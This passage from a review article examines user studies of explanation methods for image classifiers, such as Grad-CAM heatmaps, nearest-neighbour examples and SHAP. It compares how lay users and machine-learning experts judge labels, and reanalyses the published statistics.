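Grad-CAM users accepted more right labels than the confidence-only group and rejected slightly fewer wrong ones. They seem to have trusted the labels more, and d′ suggests they were also slightly better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If the confidence-only group had lowered its cut-off until it accepted as many right labels as the Grad-CAM group, it would have rejected only 54% of the wrong ones, while Grad-CAM users rejected 59%. 3-NN users accepted just as many right labels as Grad-CAM users and rejected 63% of the wrong ones, so their improvement looks mostly like better discrimination.

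These differences are also uncertain. The standard error of a difference in d′ between two groups is about 0.17, again assuming that decisions are independent. Grad-CAM's advantage of 0.13 is less than one standard error, and 3-NN's advantage of 0.24 is about one and a half standard errors.

On natural dog images, every group was much worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. The confidence-only group had a d′ of 0.47, Grad-CAM users 0.50, 3-NN users 0.39 and Extremal Perturbation users 0.35. 3-NN mainly made people more trusting. Its users accepted 73% of all labels, compared with 67% in the confidence-only group. They also rejected only 33.0% of wrong labels, compared with 41.7%, and a lower cut-off for accepting labels would alone account for about two-thirds of that difference. The 3-NN explanations therefore caused over-reliance, as one would expect with breeds that look alike.

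The salient-object map had the opposite effect on dog images. Its users accepted only 62.7% of the labels, fewer than people with no explanation, and rejected more wrong labels than any other group. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to the poor quality of the maps, which covered the dog's whole body or irrelevant parts of the scene. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the face, which looked convincing even when the label was wrong. If so, lay users trust a label when its heatmap looks sensible and doubt it when the heatmap looks odd, whether or not the heatmap has anything to do with the classifier.

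Users were not much more accurate when the heat was better placed. For correctly labelled images, Nguyen and colleagues compared each heatmap with a box that people had drawn around the object. The overlap had a correlation of 0.22 with users' accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and practically none for Grad-CAM on Dogs or for Extremal Perturbation on either collection. Many users were right even though the heat missed the object. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* takes such success as a sign that people can solve these tasks by recognising the picture alone. This seems right for ImageNet, where someone who knows what a ladle looks like hardly needs a heatmap, but it's less convincing for Dogs, where recognition often failed.

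Some of the errors on ImageNet may also be due to the dataset's official labels. 3-NN users did worse than the baseline on medium images that the classifier had labelled wrongly, but when Nguyen and colleagues looked at the ones these users had accepted, they found that the official label was debatable for about 63%. One photograph showed a conspicuous spider, but its only official label was "spider web". The neighbours also showed spiders, so they led people to a reasonable answer that counted as a mistake.

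### Later tests of similar images

The group's next large experiment did not repeat 3-NN's success on ImageNet. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested about 60 lay users per method on ImageNet and about 60 others on photographs of 200 bird species. Half of the labels were right. On ImageNet, people who saw up to five similar images scored 75.76%, while people who saw no explanation scored 81.56%. On birds, the scores were nearly equal, at 64.75% and 65.50% respectively.

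The groups judged different classifiers, which weakens this evidence against similar images. The people without an explanation checked a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-34. The others checked a classifier that labels an image by a vote among the 20 most similar training images and uses the winning label's share of the votes as its confidence score. The groups therefore saw different pictures, labels and scores, any of which could have made one group's task harder. The 2021 experiment kept all of these the same, so it is a better test of what similar images add.

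The bird results show the same shift towards acceptance as the dog results. Users of similar images rejected 33% of the wrong labels, compared with 41% for people without an explanation. Their overall accuracy implies that they also accepted about 96% of the right labels, compared with 90%. This gives a d′ of about 1.35 with similar images and 1.05 without. So similar images may have helped users tell right labels from wrong ones while also making them trust the classifier more. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the two effects would then have cancelled out in overall accuracy.

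Nguyen and colleagues also drew boxes on the photographs to show which patches of the input matched which patches of each neighbour. On ImageNet the boxes made no significant difference. On birds, users of the better version scored 69.72% and rejected 53% of the wrong labels, the most of any group. However, they accepted only 86% of the right ones, and their d′ was about 1.17, lower than that of users shown plain similar images. Most of their advantage over those users came from rejecting labels more readily. That helps when half the labels are wrong, but it would lower accuracy with a classifier that is right 85% of the time, as these bird classifiers were.

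The same problem affects the group's proposal to show one neighbour from each of several probable classes. *PCNN* reports a test with 60 lay users on birds, in which some saw five neighbours from the predicted class and others saw one from each of the top five classes:

| Neighbours shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 90.99% | 22.28% | 0.58 |
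| One from each of five classes | 79.78% | 49.31% | 0.82 |

The rise in d′ makes sense because the rival species give people something to compare the predicted one with. Overall accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%, but part of this gain came from the first group having a slightly larger share of wrong labels. If half the labels had been wrong in both groups, the gain would have been about 8 points.

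But the second group also rejected many more correct labels. Based on the rates in the table, the new selection improves people's accuracy only if the classifier is right less than about 71% of the time. The classifier in this test was right 88.59% of the time on the full set of bird photographs. If people behaved the same way at that rate, neighbours from five classes would lower their accuracy from about 83% to 76%. Their behaviour might differ, though, because people who see fewer errors may become more trusting. The new selection could still be useful to someone whose main concern is catching errors.

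A separate research team found a way to expose more errors with hardly any loss of acceptance. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested 98 lay users on the Kannada digits from their earlier study. Half of the labels were wrong, and everyone saw three training images from the predicted class. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw images typical of the class. To find typical images, the method builds a prototype from the median of each pixel across the class, then picks the training images closest to it in the regions that matter most to the classifier.

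The typical images were, by design, further from the input than ordinary neighbours were. People rated how correct each label seemed on a five-point scale. Those who saw typical images rated wrong labels 2.49, compared with 2.83 for the other group, but the two groups rated right labels almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. Those who saw typical images also judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65%, and took about 13 seconds per question, compared with 16. This is a clearer improvement in telling right labels from wrong ones than the one for birds, though handwritten digits on a plain background are much simpler than photographs.

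Neither Ford and Keane nor *PCNN* included a group that saw no explanation. Their results show that the choice of similar images matters, but not that the better choice is more useful than a label and a confidence score alone. The 2021 group's later work on birds, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), doesn't settle this for lay users either, because its participants were machine-learning experts.

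## What 11 machine-learning researchers did on the same task

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their lay-user results hold for people who understand how the explanations are computed. They repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, from a range of institutions. Five used Grad-CAM and six used 3-NN. Each judged 30 randomly chosen images, some natural and some adversarial.

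| | Grad-CAM | 3-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 102 of 150 | 138 of 180 |
| Average accuracy | 68.00% | 76.67% |
| Standard deviation between experts | 8.69 | 2.98 |
| Natural images | 70 of 104 (67.31%) | 91 of 116 (78.45%) |
| Adversarial images | 32 of 46 (69.57%) | 47 of 64 (73.44%) |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that 3-NN is more effective than heatmaps for experts too. They call the participants "domain experts", meaning people who knew how the explanations are made. Nothing suggests that the participants knew more than anyone else about birds or cooking pots.

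One strength of the study is that the experts judged the same classifier's labels on the same kind of images as the lay users, so a difference between the groups can't come from the task. Another is that each expert used a method they already knew well, which makes the study a fair test of Grad-CAM with informed users. Experts like these are also hard to recruit in large numbers, and the same research group's next expert study, three years later, had 18.

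Eleven people may be too few to support a firm conclusion. The paper's introduction describes 3-NN as "significantly more useful" than Grad-CAM for experts, but the section on the experts only calls their performance "substantially better" and reports no statistical test. The paper's Mann–Whitney tests all use data from lay users.

### Testing the 8.67-point gap

The missing test can be approximated from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes. The calculations below are not from the paper. A Welch test compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally spread out, which suits this case because the Grad-CAM scores varied about three times as much as the 3-NN scores:

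$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{8.69^2}{5}+\frac{2.98^2}{6}}\approx 4.07,\qquad t=\frac{76.67-68.00}{4.07}\approx 2.1$$

With about 4.8 degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that if the two groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for Grad-CAM to a 19-point advantage for 3-NN. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the five Grad-CAM users.

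The test assumes that the experts worked independently and that scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, though five people are too few to check the shape. Other reasonable tests give somewhat different results. An ordinary t-test, which assumes equal spreads, gives p ≈ 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. But equal spreads look doubtful here, and when the smaller group is more variable, assuming them makes the gap seem more certain than it is. Treating all 330 decisions as independent gives p ≈ 0.08.

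Nguyen and colleagues used a rank test for the lay users, so the most natural choice would be the same test for the experts. It needs individual scores, which the paper doesn't list, but the summary figures narrow them down a lot. Everyone answered 30 questions, so every score is a whole number. The six 3-NN users averaged 23 correct answers with a standard deviation of 0.89, and the only scores that fit are 22, 22, 23, 23, 24 and 24. For the five Grad-CAM users, six sets of scores fit:

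| Possible Grad-CAM scores (out of 30) | p-value of the rank test |
|---|---|
| 16, 21, 21, 21, 23 | 0.03 |
| 16, 20, 22, 22, 22 | 0.03 |
| 17, 19, 21, 21, 24 | 0.08 |
| 17, 19, 20, 23, 23 | 0.11 |
| 18, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 0.11 |
| 19, 19, 19, 20, 25 | 0.13 |

The 11 scores can be split into groups of five and six in 462 ways. Each p-value is the share of those splits that would separate the groups at least as much, in either direction, as the split in that set. Only two of the six sets would justify the word "significantly". Nguyen and colleagues have put the experts' answers and their analysis code online, so anyone can find out which set is the real one. Changing one person's score by a few questions could undo even the most favourable result.

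The attention checks add some uncertainty. Lay users had to pass all ten to stay in the ImageNet results. The two groups of experts averaged 9.80 and 9.83 out of ten, so each group missed one check in total. The lay users' rule would have excluded one expert from each group. The gap between the methods would then be between 4.3 and 13.2 points, depending on which experts were excluded.

### Natural and adversarial images

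Nguyen and colleagues point out that 3-NN did better on both natural and adversarial images, but the second result is very weak evidence. The gap on adversarial images is 3.9 points, with a standard error of almost 9 if we treat the decisions as independent. Two more correct answers from the Grad-CAM users would have put them ahead.

On natural images, experts scored 11.1 points higher with 3-NN than with Grad-CAM, with a standard error of about 6, so most of the evidence that 3-NN was better for experts comes from ordinary photographs. For lay users, the gap was larger on adversarial images, at about 5 points. On natural images it was 2.7 points (76.59% with 3-NN and 73.88% with Grad-CAM, according to the paper's appendix). Experts may use the explanations differently, but the difference between their gaps on natural and adversarial images is smaller than its standard error, so this pattern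 doesn't need an explanation yet.

The share of adversarial images also differed slightly between the groups: 31% of the Grad-CAM users' questions and 36% of the 3-NN users' questions. If both groups had seen one adversarial image in three, as in the full collection, the gap would still have been 8.7 points.

The mix of easy and hard natural images each expert saw could matter more. Lay users of Grad-CAM were right 98% of the time when the network was confident and correct, but only 40% of the time when it was confident and wrong. An expert who drew several images that the network got confidently wrong would have scored lower for that reason alone. The Welch test partly accounts for this, because luck in the draw makes individual scores more variable, but it can't separate the effect of bad luck from that of poor ability in an expert's score.

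### Did expertise change the gap?

The gap between the methods was 8.67 points for experts and 3.50 for lay users. The difference between the two gaps shows whether expertise favoured one explanation over the other:

| | Lay users | Experts | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 68.00% | −4.58 | 4.2 |
| 3-NN | 76.08% | 76.67% | +0.59 | 1.6 |
| 3-NN minus Grad-CAM | 3.50 | 8.67 | +5.17 | 4.4 |

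The bottom row estimates $\Delta(\text{3-NN})-\Delta(\text{Grad-CAM})$, the expertise effect for similar images minus the expertise effect for heatmaps. This doesn't require a confidence-only group because the baselines cancel. The estimate of 5.17 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 16. The study is therefore compatible with the gap between similar images and heatmaps being the same for experts and lay users, or several times as large for experts.

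Experts shown similar images (3-NN) scored within a point of lay users, so the larger gap among experts is not due to unusually high scores with that explanation. The estimate of this difference is reasonably precise, with an interval from about −3 to 4 points, but that precision depends on six experts with similar scores. Their standard deviation was half that of lay users given the same explanation, and a larger group would probably vary more.

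The Grad-CAM experts scored 4.58 points lower than their lay counterparts, but the interval runs from −15 to 6 points, and one person may account for most of the shortfall. In two of the six possible sets of scores, one expert got 16 out of 30 while the other four averaged 71.7%, almost the same as lay users. This is too little evidence to conclude that researchers who know the weaknesses of heatmaps reject too many correct labels.

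The comparison between experts and lay users is slightly uneven in two ways. First, the lay users had all passed every attention check, while the expert group included people who had missed one. This favours the lay users a little. Second, the experts were familiar with ImageNet, though knowing the classes probably made little difference. Before each question, lay users said whether they knew the class, and those with Grad-CAM were right 72.69% of the time on classes they knew and 72.22% on classes they didn't. With 3-NN, the figures were 76.46% and 74.32%. Even if the experts knew every class, this would predict an advantage of less than half a point over the lay averages. Experts might also know the quirks of ImageNet's official labels, but the lay data don't measure how much that helps.

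If we assume that expertise makes no difference to the gap, we can combine both groups into one estimate. Weighting each group's result by its precision gives 3-NN an advantage of 4.3 points (standard error 1.6), compared with 3.5 points (standard error 1.8) from the lay users alone. The experts supply only about a sixth of the weight, so they add just a little support for 3-NN on this task. Their result fits a gap of 3.5 points better than no gap, so it is fair to say that the two groups agree in direction.

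### The missing confidence-only group

Because no expert judged labels with only the confidence score, the benefit of either explanation for experts depends on a baseline that nobody measured. The table shows what the benefits would be under four assumed baselines:

| Experts' accuracy with confidence only | Benefit of Grad-CAM | Benefit of 3-NN |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | +4.0 | +12.7 |
| 68% | 0.0 | +8.7 |
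| 72.44% (the lay users' average) | −4.4 | +4.2 |
| 78% | −10.0 | −1.3 |

Lay users gained 0.1 points from Grad-CAM and 3.6 from 3-NN. Experts would have gained the same from Grad-CAM if their baseline were 67.9%, and the same from 3-NN if it were 73.0%. Taken at face value, the averages don't allow a single baseline to produce both gains, but the 5-point gap between the two baselines is the same uncertain difference discussed earlier. The study therefore can't rule out that experts benefit exactly as much as lay users from both explanations, or that both explanations made experts worse at the task.

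Knowing how to read a confidence score would give machine-learning researchers almost no advantage in this experiment when they have no explanation. The 300 natural images contain 50 right labels and 50 wrong ones at each of three levels of confidence (low, medium and high), so trusting confident labels and doubting unconfident ones, which is sensible with ordinary photographs, would not have helped on average.

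The lay users' 72.44% is therefore a plausible guess for the experts' baseline, and compared with that, Grad-CAM would have lowered expert accuracy by 4.4 points. This estimate is very uncertain, because the average of the five Grad-CAM scores alone has a standard error of 3.9 points and the baseline could also be wrong. For example, experts might be better than lay users at spotting the kinds of mistakes that networks make, such as mixing up two objects that often appear together. That would raise their baseline even though the confidence score was uninformative.

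Adding a confidence-only group would have been simple in principle, because that version of the task already existed, but with 11 people it would have left only three or four in each condition. Nguyen and colleagues seem to have wanted to know which explanation works better for experts, and using everyone to test the two explanations makes sense for that question.

### Who worked with which explanation

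Nguyen and colleagues assigned lay users to an explanation at random, but they chose experts for each explanation based on what those experts already knew. The Grad-CAM experts were very familiar with feature attribution (the family of methods behind saliency maps), and the 3-NN experts were very familiar with nearest-neighbour algorithms. This ensured that all the experts understood their explanation, but the two expert groups may have differed before they saw any images.

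People who work on heatmaps may be more sceptical of classifiers, for example, or may have spent more time looking at examples of their failures. People who use nearest neighbours may be more used to comparing photographs closely. The groups could also differ in ways unrelated to their research, such as patience or command of English, since only the lay users were required to have English as their first language. In groups of five and six, one unusual person can shift the average by a couple of points. The Welch test only checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance, so even a clear difference would not show that the explanations caused it.

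Giving each expert both kinds of explanation, on different images, would have removed most of the problem, because each person's results could then be compared with their own. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this with lay users because it complicates the training and switching between kinds of explanation makes the task harder. Those reasons apply less to people who already know how the methods work, and a computer vision researcher is likely to have met both.

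### Dogs, other heatmaps and wrong labels

The experts saw only ImageNet photographs, where 3-NN helped lay users most. On the experiment's mix of dog images, 3-NN hurt lay users, and it might have misled experts who don't know dog breeds just as easily. But experts would know that 3-NN searches only within the predicted class, so when the model predicts malamute, three convincing malamutes are weak evidence that the dog isn't an Eskimo dog. The dog images would have been a better test of whether this knowledge helps, because the pictures themselves leave more room for doubt.

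The experts also saw only one attribution method, Grad-CAM, which Nguyen and colleagues chose as the best in the lay ImageNet study. It was the best in their estimate for ordinary photographs, but on the mix of natural and adversarial images that the experts saw, lay users did slightly better with Extremal Perturbation, though the difference is well within chance. Leaving out the salient-object map is a bigger problem, because without that control nobody can check whether experts learn anything about the classifier from Grad-CAM.

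For natural images, the published expert results also include only overall accuracy, without separating right labels from wrong ones. The adversarial images all had wrong labels, and experts rejected 70% of them with Grad-CAM and 73% with 3-NN. Without separate results for natural images, we can't calculate d′, tell whether Grad-CAM users accepted or rejected too many labels, or estimate how experts would do on ordinary photographs, where most labels are right. Adjusting for that mix of labels removed 3-NN's lead over Grad-CAM among lay users on ImageNet, and it might do the same for experts. The raw answers online should make it possible to calculate d′ and make this adjustment, although some categories would contain only a handful of decisions.

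### Eighteen experts and 200 kinds of birds

A later experiment did separate right labels from wrong ones. For *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues recruited 18 machine-learning experts, mostly master's and doctoral students, to accept or reject a classifier's labels for bird photographs. Half of the labels were right. In one condition, the experts saw five similar images from the predicted class, with boxes marking the patches that matched the input. In the other, they could also choose which patches the classifier should use and see how its label changed.

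| | Fixed explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| Decisions | 560 | 840 |

The interactive version made no significant difference (p = 0.749). That p-value is consistent with a test that treats 70 batches of 20 decisions as if each came from a different person, although some people contributed several batches. A test that accounted for this would be even less likely to find a difference.

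Every expert saw an explanation, so we can't tell how much explanations helped them. In a rough comparison, the experts with the fixed explanation scored 3 points higher than the lay users who judged birds with the same kind of boxed display in 2022, because they caught more errors. Their d′ was about 1.30, compared with 1.17 for the lay users. The experts' figure alone has a standard error of about 0.12, even if we treat all their decisions as independent, so the difference is at most a hint that experts discriminate better. The two studies also recruited people differently, and the experts may have been more motivated.

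The experts still accepted about four in ten wrong labels, and those with the interactive version were swayed by whether the label changed when they changed the patches. They rejected only 52.55% of the wrong labels that stayed the same, compared with 62.11% of those that changed to another wrong label and 65.43% of those that changed to the right one. Changes also misled them when the original label was right. They accepted 90.80% of the right labels that stayed the same but 75.21% of those that changed. Some of this may be because labels that change belong to harder pictures. But a wrong label can easily stay the same for reasons unrelated to the bird. This classifier picks 50 candidate images before it compares patches, so if the true species is not among them, no choice of patches can produce the right answer.

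## How knowing machine learning changes the way people read explanations

Knowing machine learning could change how people read a heatmap in at least four ways. Experts might discount it because they know it is coarse, or read too much into it because they can imagine using it to diagnose the network. They might trust it because they know the method well, or treat it as one clue and look for others. You can't tell from an expert's accuracy score how they used the explanation, because someone who ignores a Grad-CAM map and someone who studies it closely may both get 21 out of 30 questions right.

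These habits would affect accuracy differently. Discounting a heatmap reduces its effect, whether it would have helped or misled. Over-reading and trust make people accept more labels, which improves accuracy when most labels are right. Looking for other evidence helps only if there is some to find. Most of the research on these habits concerns tables of data and simulated robots, so it applies only indirectly to photographs.

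### Faith in numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. The students had already taken exams on the type of algorithm used in the experiment. The others were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

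Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and needing robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in everyday English, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. The robot always makes the move with the highest value. If the values are 1.2 for left and 3.4 for right, the robot will go right, but nobody can tell from the numbers whether it is avoiding a boulder or heading for the food.

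Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed, and explained their rankings in writing. The study therefore measured perceptions and stated preferences, not accuracy, and it used no saliency maps. Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons best. The AI students were more favourable than the other group towards the robot that displayed numbers, as these odds of giving it a higher rank show:

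| Quality ranked | Students' odds relative to the other group's | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 8.8 times | 0.006 |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | 2.7 times | 0.005 |
| Friendliness | 2.3 times | 0.160 |
| Confidence in its ability | 2.1 times | 0.029 |
| Intelligence | 1.5 times | 0.178 |

The students still found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, yet they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The other group had no clear preference on intelligence, although it preferred the announcements on everything else. Ehsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were more inclined to trust numbers. The last row of the table only weakly supports that, because the two groups' intelligence rankings did not differ significantly for the robot with the numbers. They did differ for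 the robot that announced its moves, which the students ranked lower. The differences in confidence and second chances are better evidence that an AI background makes numbers more appealing.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude from the written answers that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons. The students took numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, and many expected to use the numbers to debug it, even if they couldn't interpret them yet. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, and fewer still guessed what the numbers represented. Some people without an AI background reasoned that anything producing numbers they couldn't understand must be intelligent.

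The students' faith had some basis, because Q-values determine the robot's moves, and anyone who knew which number belonged to which move could predict the next move. But all three robots ran the same algorithm, so the numbers were no reason to expect one of them to perform better. People could easily make a similar mistake with Grad-CAM. For ResNet-34, the heatmap shows exactly which cells raised the class score. Someone who knows this may feel they understand why the network classified the image as "lorikeet" when they only know where it responded.

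The confidence score could be even more tempting to rely on, since everyone doing the verification task sees it. If an AI background makes people rely on it more, this would not have helped the experts Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2021, because the score was uninformative on the study's mix of natural images.

An introductory course doesn't make someone a machine-learning expert, though, and the students probably differed from the online workers in other ways, such as how often they used AI. Professionals who build models might be more skeptical of numbers, or they might just trust their usual tools more.

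### Trust in a well-known tool

By 2020, researchers were already worried that professionals trusted explanation tools too much. That year, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model with one of two tools. Some used a generalised additive model, which is simple enough that the effect of each input can be plotted. The others used SHAP, a popular program that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Both tools worked on tables of data, so the study included no saliency maps.

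SHAP calculates an input's contribution as the change in the prediction when that input's value is added, averaged over the possible orders of adding the inputs. Suppose a model estimates the chance that someone has a high income. The estimate is 20% with no information about the person, 40% with only their education, 30% with only their age, and 60% with both. Education adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is 25 points. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its contribution is 15 points. The two contributions add up to the 40-point difference between 20% and 60%.

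Kaur and colleagues used data from the 1994 US census and deliberately added faults to it. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the age with 38. The model learned that 38-year-olds were especially likely to earn a lot, and the plots had a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, and only one questioned a list of jobs in which federal employees appeared under three different names. One participant couldn't explain the spike but accepted it because the plot showed it so clearly.

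Another participant ran a separate statistical test on age and was reassured when the result agreed with SHAP. But the test used the same corrupted data, so the agreement was not evidence that the ages were right. Looking for other evidence protects an expert better only if that evidence could have contradicted the explanation.

Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, rather than because they knew how the methods worked. One didn't fully understand SHAP values, but knew that the program was popular and assumed there was a good reason for showing them.

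Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data. Even with a tutorial, fewer than 6% could accurately describe the scores in the plots of individual predictions, and about 2% could do so for the other plots. About half the participants saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model, but were not detectably less willing to deploy it.

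People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Their reluctance was appropriate because the training data had faults. However, nobody in the survey saw a model trained on clean data, so experienced people may be more reluctant to deploy any model. Experience was also only modestly negatively correlated with confidence in the model (−0.27) and in the explanations (−0.17), accounting for about 7% and 3% of the variation.

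Since the survey had no lay group, it can't show that data scientists trusted these tools more than other people would. The 2021 image experiment provides a small check, because each expert used a method they knew well. If familiarity had made them too trusting, they should have accepted more of the wrong labels on adversarial images than lay users did. Both groups rejected about 70% of these labels when they used Grad-CAM. But the experts made only 46 of these decisions, so the groups could still plausibly differ by ten points in either direction.

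### Looking for other evidence

Kaur also co-authored a more recent study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which separated data scientists by skill and found much more scepticism. The researchers interviewed 12 experts and 11 novices and watched them use SHAP. They sorted participants with a test of AI knowledge and checked the result in an interview. Their first round of recruitment failed because most people with high scores knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers then recruited again through universities, industry groups and personal contacts.

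The study compared people who knew some machine learning with people who knew more, so the novices in its final group were not lay users. They rated their machine-learning knowledge at 4.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for the experts, and nearly all the participants had a postgraduate degree.

Each participant thought aloud while exploring data on Titanic passengers, a model that predicted who survived, and a set of SHAP plots. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, using SHAP or any other method they liked.

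| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in answers (out of 7) | 5.95 | 6.1 |
| Share of session spent on the SHAP tutorial | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Share of session spent exploring SHAP plots | 31.6% | 32.1% |

The study measured how accurately people answered questions about a model, not how well they decided whether to accept its predictions. The novices' advantage was about two-thirds of a question. Its standard error, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 7 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. Everyone worked with SHAP, so we don't know how much the plots helped either group.

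The interviews and observations are more informative. Naqvi and colleagues describe the novices as driven by curiosity. They moved quickly from the data to the plots, made up stories to explain what they saw, and went back to the plots before answering questions. Many treated SHAP's output as the truth about the model. The experts were driven by efficiency and caution. They began with the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses, read one plot of each type and skimmed the rest, and often wrote code to check patterns themselves.

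Some of the experts' caution was reasonable. They wanted to know how SHAP calculated its values, which the tutorial hadn't made clear to them. One expert couldn't tell whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. It is the amount by which one input changed one prediction. These experts knew a lot about machine learning but not about SHAP, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had picked experts who knew the method in their study. Someone who understands SHAP might be less wary of it, or wary for better reasons.

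Several other experts wrongly blamed SHAP when the plots revealed odd patterns caused by the data or the model, and they used it even less as a result. Only two recognised that the plots had exposed a real problem. An expert could make the same mistake with a heatmap. If Grad-CAM highlights a branch instead of the bird and the expert decides the method is unreliable, they ignore good evidence against the label.

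Novices liked simple bar charts, while experts preferred dense plots and tables that let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions. If this preference carries over to images, experts may like three similar photographs better than a heatmap, because photographs leave them more to compare. We can't infer from this preference which would make them more accurate.

Experts in 2026 seem less easily reassured by SHAP than data scientists were in 2020. This may be partly because the newer study separates experts from novices, since more experienced respondents also tended to be more doubtful in the 2020 survey. Data scientists may also have become more critical of SHAP, but the two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether they have.

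*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar pattern: self-described AI experts trusted misleading written explanations less than people unfamiliar with AI did (4.21 against 4.72 on a seven-point scale). However, the numbers of ratings suggest that this comparison rests on about five experts and one unfamiliar person.

Caution is less useful when there is nothing else to check. The data scientists could test their suspicions with code, but someone verifying a bird label has only the photograph, the definition, the sample images and the confidence score. An expert who distrusts the heatmap has to rely on their knowledge of birds, just like a lay user who never saw the heatmap.

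### Discounting a coarse heatmap

The most obvious advantage of understanding Grad-CAM is knowing that the edge of a blob means little. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) had a suitable sample for studying this, with 24 participants, six for each combination of high or low machine-learning knowledge and high or low knowledge of birds. With enough participants, this design could separate the effects of the two kinds of expertise. The bar for high machine-learning knowledge was fairly low, though, since people qualified if they said they had taken a course or worked with a machine-learning system.

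This study used saliency maps on photographs, unlike the studies of robots and tables. It also used concept explanations, which score the importance of features such as "wings", and prototype explanations, which show important regions from training images. All the explanations were mock-ups. Each participant tried every type in four versions: a fixed display, one with a slider for hiding less important parts, one that named parts of the bird when the user pointed at them, and one that let the user edit the bird and watch the explanation change.

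Participants had about two minutes with each display and then named the parts of the bird that the explanation showed as most and least important. Panigrahi and colleagues report ratings and stated preferences but not the accuracy of these answers, so it is unclear who read the heatmaps correctly. Participants preferred explanations that named the parts over both the fixed display and the editable one.

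The paper contains very little on differences between the four groups. Twelve people found the editable version confusing, including five of the six who knew little about either birds or machine learning. If confusion had nothing to do with knowledge, at least five of those six would still be among the twelve about 8% of the time. Even if the pattern is real, it could be due to a lack of either kind of knowledge.

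Careful testing doesn't seem to require a background in machine learning. In 61 of the 72 trials with the editable version, participants changed one part of the bird at a time and put it back before trying another. Even if all 11 exceptions came from the 12 people with little machine-learning knowledge, they would still have worked this way in 25 of their 36 trials. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe, a form of confirmation bias that could also affect debugging.

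The features that people liked could make a real Grad-CAM map look more precise than it is. When a user pointed at the heatmap, the display named the nearest part of the bird, and the slider replaced the colours with a sharp-edged mask. But one cell of ResNet-34's 7-by-7 grid may contain a small bird's beak, eye and throat. Someone who knows this should hesitate to call the beak the most important part, while a lay user has no reason to doubt the name on the screen. The study doesn't establish whether experts do hesitate, because it used mock-up heatmaps and didn't report experts' answers separately.

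A fairly simple, direct test would be to show people the same Grad-CAM map once as a smooth blob and once as 49 plain squares, and ask each time which part of the bird mattered most and how sure they were. If experts already allow for the coarse grid, their answers should hardly change, while lay users should become less sure when they see the squares. Adding the verification task would show whether seeing the squares affects accuracy. The effect would probably be small if Chen and colleagues are right that people need intuition about the task to spot a model's errors, because seeing the grid doesn't teach anyone what a lorikeet looks like.

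## Experts using saliency maps to choose and debug models

If a classifier correctly labels a photograph "gila woodpecker" but the heatmap highlights the cactus under the bird, someone checking the label should still accept it. But a developer deciding whether to release the classifier should worry that it may fail on a woodpecker sitting on a fence. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call questions about one prediction local and questions about a whole model global. Müller's review makes a similar distinction between tasks about the image and tasks about the model. A global question has the same answer whichever picture the developer looks at, so many heatmaps can together provide good evidence even if each one is weak.

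If machine-learning expertise helps people use saliency maps for any task, it should help them choose and debug models. Finding out what is wrong with a model requires knowing how training goes wrong, which machine-learning experts know more about than anyone else, whereas checking a bird label mostly requires knowing about birds. Experts also don't need to know much about woodpeckers to suspect a problem when the saliency map for a woodpecker photo highlights a cactus.

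### Choosing between two models

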